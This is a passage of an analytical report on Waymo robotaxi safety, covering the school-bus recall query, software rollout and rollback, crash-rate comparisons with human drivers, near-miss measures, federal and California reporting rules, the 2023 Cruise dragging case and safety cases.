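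Incidents continued after the hotfix. On 1 December a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January. The later incidents include the January one in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

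### What the recall query says

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query checks whether a recall has cured the defect. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) reports that "a majority of the incidents" identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

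A query is not a finding. NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed, and it could close the query without further action.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the word "majority" could describe very different outcomes, and that NHTSA has not published the total. If the agency identified 25 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix was complete and 26 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters. If there were 200 afterwards, the rate would have doubled. Summer holidays and changes in fleet size also complicate the comparison. The useful figure is the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered.

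Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies keep updating (EcoloAuto, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*).

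The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations automatically. It's weaker evidence elsewhere, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in Waymo's first known event. The reply is also compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the November fix may have been incomplete and later updates may have worked better.

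It fits less well with the December 2025 claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the updates had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025)). Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally, and Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. But human drivers far outnumber Waymos in Austin, so the totals alone can't support Peña's claim.

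### How to release an update

Before an update reaches passengers, engineers can feed the new software the recorded sensor data from each car that passed a school bus and check whether it now waits. The recording is reliable only until the new software acts differently. If the original car drove off after four seconds and the new software waits, the recording doesn't show what a waiting car's sensors would have detected next, so a simulator has to generate that data.

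Engineers then vary each incident in simulation. Five approach directions, four bus positions, three lighting conditions and ten traffic arrangements give 600 versions of one event. The variations should include ordinary encounters as well as difficult ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) recommends this because tests of hard cases alone don't show how a system performs across its ODD.

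Regression tests check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A car that never moved out of anyone's way would pass every school-bus test but block an ambulance, so the tests for Waymo's hotfix also needed to include emergency vehicles. Op den Camp and de Gelder mention a French principle, usually shortened to GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. An operator should also apply this principle to each important type of situation, because safety can improve overall while getting worse around school buses.

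The update then goes to a small first group of cars. Waymo's August release may already have gone through this stage, since it took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet. Waymo knows of no event caused by the fault in that time, but a small group can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose each car meets one stopped bus per school day and the fault appears in one encounter out of 500. Over ten school days, 30 cars would have about a 45 per cent chance of revealing it, while 300 cars would be almost certain to. The choice of cars matters as much as the number, because a group that works mostly at night will hardly ever meet a school bus.

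The operator should decide which results will stop the release before it begins, so that nobody is tempted to excuse a bad one. One confirmed case of passing a loading bus should stop it. For common events such as hard braking, the threshold has to allow for chance. If the old version brakes hard 20 times per 10,000 miles on average, the operator might stop the release if the first group brakes hard 30 or more times in its 10,000 miles. That rule would have about a 2 per cent chance of stopping an update that left the rate unchanged, and about a 96 per cent chance of stopping one that doubled it.

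If the first group stays below the thresholds, the update goes to the rest of the fleet in larger steps. When the update is an urgent fix, this gradual rollout leaves the known fault in some cars for longer. Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet in November. It could have started with the cars in Austin and Atlanta, or kept cars without the hotfix off the road during school hours.

### What simulation can miss

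A simulator contains only the situations and behaviour that its builders put into it. If simulated drivers always stop for the bus, the simulator won't show how the car responds when other drivers go past, as they did in Austin in January. If it leaves out remote assistants, it can't show what happens when one gives a wrong answer. It may also make the stop arm easier to see than it really is in low sun.

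To test how well a simulator matches the road, engineers can recreate recorded drives that they did not use to build it, run the same software version and compare when the car detected the stop arm, where it began to brake and whether it stayed stopped. If the car detects the arm at 90 metres in simulation but at only 60 metres on the road, the simulator makes detection too easy, and a simulated pass is weak evidence that the car will stop on the road. After release, engineers can also compare the simulator's predicted failure rate with the rate on the road.

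Matching the car's behaviour is not enough, because a safety estimate also depends on how often each situation arises. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a calculation that can be written as

risk = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

where the sum covers all the situations in the ODD. If school buses stop ten times as often as the operator assumes, their share of the risk will be ten times too low, even in a simulator that reproduces every encounter perfectly. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want operators to validate the collection of scenarios and the way they choose tests from it, as well as the models of sensors, vehicles and people.

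Physical tests can reveal errors in the simulator, but they cover few cases. A school transport official, apparently from Austin, lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. He said in testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature that afterwards "they had another two or three violations". If each car had made a run every three minutes, the test would have included 160 encounters, giving it only about a 27 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 500 encounters. A car park also has no drivers overtaking the bus and no driveways for the bus to block.

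### Go back, fix forward or narrow the limits

Tesla showed in October 2021 how quickly cars can be returned to an older software version. On 23 October it began sending out version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, which drives under a human driver's supervision. By the next day drivers were reporting false collision warnings, and some cars had braked unnecessarily. Tesla returned cars to version 10.2 that day and began distributing a corrected version, 10.3.1, on 25 October. It later recalled 11,704 vehicles and traced the fault to a lost connection between two chips in the car's computer.

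Tesla had two advantages that Waymo lacked. Its fault appeared within hours, in front of drivers who could report it, whereas Waymo's appeared only near a school bus and often with nobody in the car. Tesla also had a recent software version without the fault.

Waymo instead wrote new software to fix the fault. It ordered the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and finished updating its cars 18 days later. In October, once its engineers had linked the fault to the August update, Waymo could in principle have gone back to the previous version. It doesn't explain in the recall report why it didn't. One good reason would be that the older software also passed buses. If, for example, the old version failed in one encounter out of 1,000 and the August version in one out of 500, going back would only have halved the failure rate, and the cars would have lost the update's other improvements.

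After the November fix, rolling back to the previous software became an even worse option, because that is the version Waymo recalled. If the fix proves inadequate, the company has to release another one or restrict where and when its cars drive.

Old software may also be incompatible with the rest of the system. Suppose a new map format marks bus-only lanes with a code that the previous software can't read. The old version might reject the map or treat those lanes as open. Restoring the old map as well would show streets that have since closed as open. If the cameras have been replaced, a model trained on images from the old ones may misinterpret images from the new ones. If the operator has added freeways since the old version, it must remove them when it restores that version, because it never approved that version for them.

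An operator can therefore keep the previous version usable only by testing it with each new map and each hardware change. This gets harder with every release, so a company may reasonably maintain just one or two old versions.

Narrowing the ODD works even when nobody knows the cause of a failure. Waymo did this in 2026 after its cars drove into floodwater and freeway work zones. For school buses, Austin demanded a limit covering more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and Waymo would have lost much of its business there. A narrower limit might have closed only the streets with bus stops around the scheduled pickup times, with some allowance for late buses. The district would have had to share its timetable, and it probably would have done so.

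The best time for such a limit was between 30 October, when Waymo knew the cause and had decided on the hotfix, and 17 November, when the last car received it. When the district sent its demand on 20 November, Waymo could reasonably hope the problem was over. It should have reconsidered the limit after the violation on 1 December.

### The records a rollback needs

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) gives a good idea of what an operator should be able to produce after a bad release. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each car at the time of each incident, the versions before and after every relevant change, and whether and when Waymo had withdrawn the old version. It also asked whether the changed parts would work with earlier versions.

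| Record | What it shows | In the school-bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Version in each car, with the time of installation | Whether a car had the fix when it passed a bus | Would settle the five violations after 5 November |
| Trigger for the decision | Whether the operator acted at the threshold it had set | A rise in the rate of events, found in October |
| Time to complete | How long cars kept driving with a known fault | 18 days from the decision to the last car |
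| Incidents before and after, per stopped bus | Whether the fix worked | NHTSA asked for incidents and encounters |
| Maps and hardware that each version supports | Whether the operator can go back at all | NHTSA asked about earlier versions |

The operator should measure time to complete until the last car has changed, since the last few can take much longer than the rest. A car that was in a repair shop during the rollout may come back weeks later with the withdrawn version, and the version check at dispatch should catch it. The operator should also practise going back to the old version on a few parked cars, so that if it won't start with the current map, they find out in the depot rather than during an emergency.

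## Waymo's crash record: what miles and near misses can show

Waymo linked its school-bus fault to 12 citations but no collisions, so those violations don't appear in its crash statistics. The statistics are still the best evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo publishes them on its Safety Impact hub, and the latest edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little.

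| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes implied | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 77–85% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 13 | 92–98% |

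Waymo shows its own 95% intervals as error bars on its charts. The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exact. They account only for random variation, so the true figure could fall outside them if the benchmark is badly chosen.

Waymo's staff produce the comparison, using a method from three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures have not been peer-reviewed, but Waymo publishes the mileage, the list of crashes and the benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation.

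### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It then adjusts for location, because its cars do much of their driving in dense districts where crashes are common.

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five, and a fleet with one crash per million miles has a crash rate 80 per cent lower than the benchmark, instead of 67 per cent lower than the average. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

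Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, when it compares its fleet with human drivers, because a crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so an analyst who compared a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

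NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it does this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 per cent. The correction makes the reduction larger, but most of the difference remains without it. Waymo doesn't correct its serious-injury and airbag benchmarks for underreporting, which probably makes those results slightly conservative.

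The problem is worse for minor crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, called their comparison of all crashes with any damage or injury inconclusive because they could not estimate a comparable human crash rate.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that were not touched. The moped rider who fell in front of a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2024 would not have been counted even if the rider had broken a leg. This rule makes the comparison with police data fair, but it leaves out injuries that a robotaxi can cause without contact.

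### Independent checks and objections

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash count, and still excluded 78 per cent as too minor.

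This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower (95% interval 60 to 75) than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The study is a preprint submitted to a journal, and its central judgement is subjective. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own earlier result.

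The two analyses differ most in Austin, where Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers and Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS figure for Austin comes from only two Waymo crashes, so chance could explain the gap. The difference in San Francisco is harder to attribute to chance, because the IIHS team had 25 Waymo crashes there and found a crash rate only 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The team counts 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmark for the Bay Area is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busiest streets, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area. Waymo's current Bay Area injury rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own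 benchmark, but would be 47 per cent below the IIHS figure. Waymo's weighting seems right in principle, but someone outside the company should check it, and Waymo publishes the data to make that possible.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the benchmark problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. This method needs no mileage data and can include every company that files federal reports. The results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

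Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company now drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger. Waymo answers most of this objection by replying that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

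Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites other critics who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with drivers of recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles. Emergency braking works mainly against rear-end collisions, whereas Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark.

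The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe", because people can drive much better than they do on average. Waymo says it is measuring the change from how people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Professional drivers would be a tougher benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, but by then Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there to the state.

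### The rule of three

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles to get a clear result. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how many it needs. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If an event has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*.

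About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show a rate no worse than that, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or about 250 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has varied between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the distance needed ranges from 273 million miles at the lowest rate to 214 million at the highest.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, and their record includes at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing driver struck the rider and fled, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix. Waymo's cars don't seem to have caused either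 crash, but the comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault because the human figures do.

With two events, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, so Waymo would need about 525 million miles for the upper bound to match the national rate. Its 271 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the national rate, although the best estimate is 0.7.

The national rate is also too strict a benchmark. It counts deaths, whereas Waymo's two cases are fatal crashes involving its cars, and a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death but involves both cars. Teoh and colleagues' data show 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough. With two fatal crashes, Waymo needs about 286 million miles,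 which it has nearly driven.

Assessing how cars behave around stopped school buses takes far less evidence. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus ends in a violation, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters with no violations, or about 4,700 with one. The four-hour car-park test included about 160 encounters, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 53. On the road, 3,000 cars that each met one stopped bus a day would reach 3,000 encounters in one school day.

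However, the count has to include every stopped bus, because if the cars count only the buses they recognise, they leave out the encounters most likely to end in a violation. Cameras on the buses, like those in Austin, would provide an independent count.

### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo groups all versions together because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. About 37 per cent of its miles come from the first half of 2026, so the total is weighted towards recent versions, but it still doesn't describe the current one.

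If a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone show only that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit 25 times the national rate. Miles driven by earlier versions add some confidence because the versions have much in common, but how much they add depends on what changed, which the total mileage doesn't show. For school buses, they may add none. The August 2025 update introduced a new fault, so 3,000 encounters without an error in July would have been no evidence about the cars on the road in September.

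New cities raise a similar problem because Waymo has driven fewer miles there. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet no safer than them would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had ten, and the chance of such a fleet having none is below 1 in 10,000. The comparison covers five cities, but Infobae reports that Waymo operates in more than ten.

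The road type can matter even more. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes freeways, so these results provide almost no evidence about the driving covered by California's freeway ban.

### What near misses add

A company can't wait for serious crashes to judge a new version, because it might have to drive tens of millions of miles first. Milder events happen much more often. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events.

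Near misses are even more frequent, and operators can count several kinds. One measure is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Like the other measures, time to collision can improve even if the driving has not.

| Measure | What the operator counts | How the number can fall without safer driving |
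|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a set limit | The car brakes just below the limit and accepts a smaller gap |
| Time to collision | Moments when it drops below a set limit | The car fails to detect the other road user |
| Closed-lane entries | Cars that pass cones or a barrier | The car fails to recognise the closure, so nobody logs the entry |
| Immobilizations | Cars stuck until someone intervenes | The car drives on when it should have stopped |

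An operator can also lower any rate per mile by adding easy miles, such as empty trips at quiet times. Outside data would make such gaming harder, as would publishing the measures together, since a car that never stops, for instance, will have few immobilizations but probably more closed-lane entries.

A near-miss measure is useful as a warning only if it predicts crashes. To test hard braking, an operator could record its rate in each district in spring and check whether the districts with the most hard braking also have the most injury crashes per mile in summer. The operator would have to define hard braking beforehand and repeat the test on later data. The best evidence would be a software change that reduced near misses and was followed by fewer crashes of the same kind. The hub includes no such test. Waymo's 183 injury crashes might support a rough version of the district comparison,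 but three serious crashes are too few for either test.

Results from human drivers may not apply to robotaxis. People often brake hard because they looked away, whereas a robotaxi may brake hard because it reacted in time to someone else's mistake. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice. Hard braking by a Waymo may therefore predict that another vehicle will hit it from behind.

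Closed-lane entries are worth counting even without proof that they predict collisions, because only the barrier separates workers from the traffic.

### What companies must report, and what they can hide

Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. At first, any physical contact could qualify. Since 16 June 2025, the order has used property-damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so a fall in reported crashes after that date doesn't by itself show better driving. Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes how it handled the change.

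Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, but this count is easy to misread because it doesn't show how severe the crashes were. In 41 per cent of the reported collisions that Waymo analysed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The federal reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private.

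The order is also a poor source on near misses. *Data* reports that federal crash records contained no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, yet the company had told NHTSA in a recall report about six entries into work zones there in April 2026.

Companies may claim confidentiality for a crash report's software version, its written narrative, and whether the car was inside its ODD. Outsiders need this information to find out whether an update or a new type of road has raised the risk. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

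California's new rules fill some of these gaps. Companies must report mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilizations. In return, the California DMV dropped its requirement to report every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. The department decided that the figures were not a meaningful measure of safety, since they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company could also improve its figure simply by telling test drivers to intervene less.

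The replacement may undercount immobilizations because their definition depends partly on manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. If advice from a remote assistant doesn't count as intervention, a car that blocks a street for ten minutes before an assistant frees it might not appear in the figures. The California DMV didn't list closed-lane entries among the new measures when it announced the rules.

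How useful these reports are to outsiders also depends on what the department may release. In 2022 a Sacramento judge granted Waymo an injunction blocking the public-records release of parts of its permit application that the company considered trade secrets.

### What Cruise left out

The reports also depend on the company's honesty. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

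Cruise's first public statements and first reports to NHTSA described the human driver's collision and the Cruise car's braking but left out the dragging. The California DMV said Cruise had shown DMV officials video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise later hired a law firm, which concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody had told them about the dragging.

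The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide within days. It recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

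Including the dragging would hardly have changed Cruise's crash statistics. The woman's injuries were serious, so a database would record one serious-injury crash either way. But the fault was in those few seconds, when a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe moved it with her underneath. An investigator who had only Cruise's first account would have blamed the human driver and found nothing to fix in the software.

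### A low average and a recurring fault

Philip Koopman warns, according to Infobae, that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down awkward cases. A dashboard can do this even when every figure is correct. Waymo's comparison counts an event only if someone is hurt or an airbag opens, so it does not show how often the company's cars enter closed freeway lanes or illegally pass school buses.

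Even a fault that injured people might not show in Waymo's overall crash rate. Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses each school day and illegally passes 1 in 1,000 of them, or three a day. If one pass in 500 hits a child, that will happen about once every 167 school days, or roughly once a school year. At its recent pace Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, so one more injury crash would raise its injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 0.675 per million miles. Waymo could still report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or about 620 fewer that year by its own benchmark.

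## Safety cases: what Waymo publishes and what regulators require

A low crash rate can hide a recurring fault, so an operator also needs to argue, failure by failure, that its cars are safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument in writing. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) notes that industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster. Oil companies in British waters, for example, had to write them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In April 2026, California adopted rules that require safety cases from companies that want to run driverless cars.

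### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement the company wants a reader to accept, such as "the car will not enter a closed freeway lane". The context limits the claim to certain cars, software, roads, speeds and weather. Evidence includes test results, records and analyses. Test results alone aren't a safety case, because the company must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. This explanation is called the argument, and it usually splits the claim into smaller claims that engineers can test.

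A defeater is a fact that would make the argument fail. It may show that the claim is false, as when a car enters a closed lane, or that the evidence is too weak. If engineers tested cone recognition only on daytime video, the results don't support a claim about night driving, even if the car recognizes cones well in the dark.

No company can prove that a car will never behave in a particular way, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that a vehicle in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves as its designers intended. Writers of safety cases therefore usually aim to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The international standards that Favarò and colleagues draw on define unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts.

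That definition is too vague to test, so the standards add an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk the company will accept, and a validation target, which is the value it must reach to show that it has met the criterion. For closed lanes, the criterion might be that the cars enter them no more often than attentive human drivers do. The target might be 4,000 encounters with closed lanes without an entry.

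### A small case for closed freeway lanes

The example below is an illustration, not Waymo's own safety case. Its context is a fleet of driverless cars, all running one version of the software, on California freeways at up to 65 mph, day and night.

| Part | Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | The router avoids every scheduled closure | Daily comparison of the cars' maps with the road authority's schedule | A crew starts early or closes a different lane |
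| Perception | The car recognises an unmapped closure from 155 metres | Tests on recordings of real closures | The recordings leave out a common type of closure |
| Planning | A car that recognises a closure stays out | Simulation with other hazards nearby | The car gives another hazard too much weight |
| Road trials | The whole system works in traffic | Thousands of closures met with a specialist at the wheel | The specialist had to take over to prevent an entry |
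| Monitoring | The operator detects every entry and stops freeway service before another happens | Reports from road crews and police, and practice shutdowns | The fleet keeps driving on freeways and enters again |

The parts may each look strong and still add up to a weak case. Suppose that on an average night the quickest routes for 200 trips pass through a closed lane. The maps exclude 95 per cent of these closures. The car recognises 99 per cent of the rest in time, and then stays out in 99.5 per cent of cases. The chance of an entry on each of these trips is

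0.05 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.00075

or about 1 in 1,340, so the fleet enters a closed lane about once a week. To confirm that rate on the road, the operator would need about 4,000 such trips without an entry.

The calculation also depends on which closures the 99 per cent came from. Most recorded closures are probably planned and well marked, whereas those missing from the map may be emergency closures with a few cones and no warning signs. If the car recognises only 90 per cent of those, the fleet enters a closed lane about once a night. A reviewer who checked each row of the table separately would miss this.

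In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the closure on US-101, which disproves the main claim of this case. At least one of the claims about maps, perception and planning must also be false, although the public accounts don't show which. The traffic break on I-280 that month shows that the case's context is incomplete, because a case built around cones and fixed stretches of road doesn't cover a closure that moves with patrol cars.

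The monitoring claim also fails. Under this safety case, Waymo would have stopped freeway service after the first entry into closed lanes in October, but its cars were still entering them on 9 November.

The operator could repair the safety case by improving the software and running new tests. It could also limit the claim to a narrower context, such as freeways with no roadwork scheduled that night.

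### How Waymo builds its case

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo divide hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones. A failed sensor is architectural, entering a closed lane is behavioural, and a remote assistant's wrong answer is operational. The safety case covers the whole ride service, including dispatch and remote assistance, because Waymo thinks a fleet can be assessed thoroughly only at that level. The Austin school-bus error supports this choice, since a case limited to the driving software would have left out the remote assistant.

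Waymo then assesses whether the case is credible. Reviewers check the arguments from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up, and they check whether staff follow the process as written. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside summary, stresses that Waymo treats this work as continuous, with confidence growing as the cars drive. The 2023 paper, which describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper", does not judge whether the cars are safe.

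*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo approves a release. Waymo's safety framework consists of the principles, methods and governance it uses to approve each new configuration of hardware and software. In its safety case, Waymo documents this framework and tests whether it is sound. Waymo's central argument is therefore that anyone who applies the framework consistently will approve only releases that are safe enough.

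This saves Waymo from writing a new case for every update. It also means a bad release is evidence against the framework as well as the software. Waymo used the framework to approve the August 2025 update that made cars pass school buses, so it should be able to explain what it changed in its approval process afterwards.

The framework has twelve criteria. Five of them cover most of the failures that have troubled robotaxis in service:

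| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start | A model driver who is sober and watching the road |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, both real and simulated | Adjusted human crash rates and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates, with separate attention to fast roads |
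| Rules of the road | Violations per mile, or successes per encounter | Targets for each priority rule |
| High severity | Situations that could cause grave injuries | How many of them the tests cover, and how often new ones turn up |

The others include system safety, cybersecurity, and how the cars behave around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run the candidate software through a fixed set of simulated scenarios and score each for collisions and serious injuries. Waymo considers the results alongside those of other methods and may change the scope or scale of its service in response.

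Waymo does not add the criteria up into one score. Favarò and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that nobody can yet calculate a single total for such different risks, so reviewers have to weigh numbers and judgements together. An unfinished item doesn't necessarily block a release. If the software has not passed the test for a requirement, Waymo assesses the danger and tracks anything above "Very Low" through its risk management process.

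Waymo's own governance bodies decide whether to approve each release. The company publishes its criteria but deliberately left the targets out of its 2025 paper, because it wants industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. In a post about the criteria, Waymo (2025) similarly says that the industry has no consensus on how a company should build its safety case. Other Waymo papers describe how the company sets some targets. Waymo has not published the safety case itself or the results that led it to approve each release.

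Outsiders therefore can't tell how the closed-lane entries relate to Waymo's standards. The rules-of-the-road criterion allows for success rates per encounter, the kind of figure Waymo could use to answer California's regulator. The entries have several possible explanations, each requiring a different fix. The software may have met a target for closed lanes that was too lenient, or missed the target and been approved anyway. Waymo may also have had no such target, or its tests may have predicted far fewer entries than occurred.

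### What TÜV SÜD examined

According to Waymo, the 2025 safety-case audit examined the company's processes. TÜV SÜD reviewed its policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the programme, and interviewed staff to check that they applied those policies. Waymo reports that the programme followed all the guidance in the industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases.

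The audit provides some assurance, because an auditor who interviews staff has a fair chance of finding out if a disorderly process has caused the company to lose track of a failed test or keep an old result after a software change. But a well-run process can still produce a wrong conclusion if the evidence is poor or the target is too lenient.

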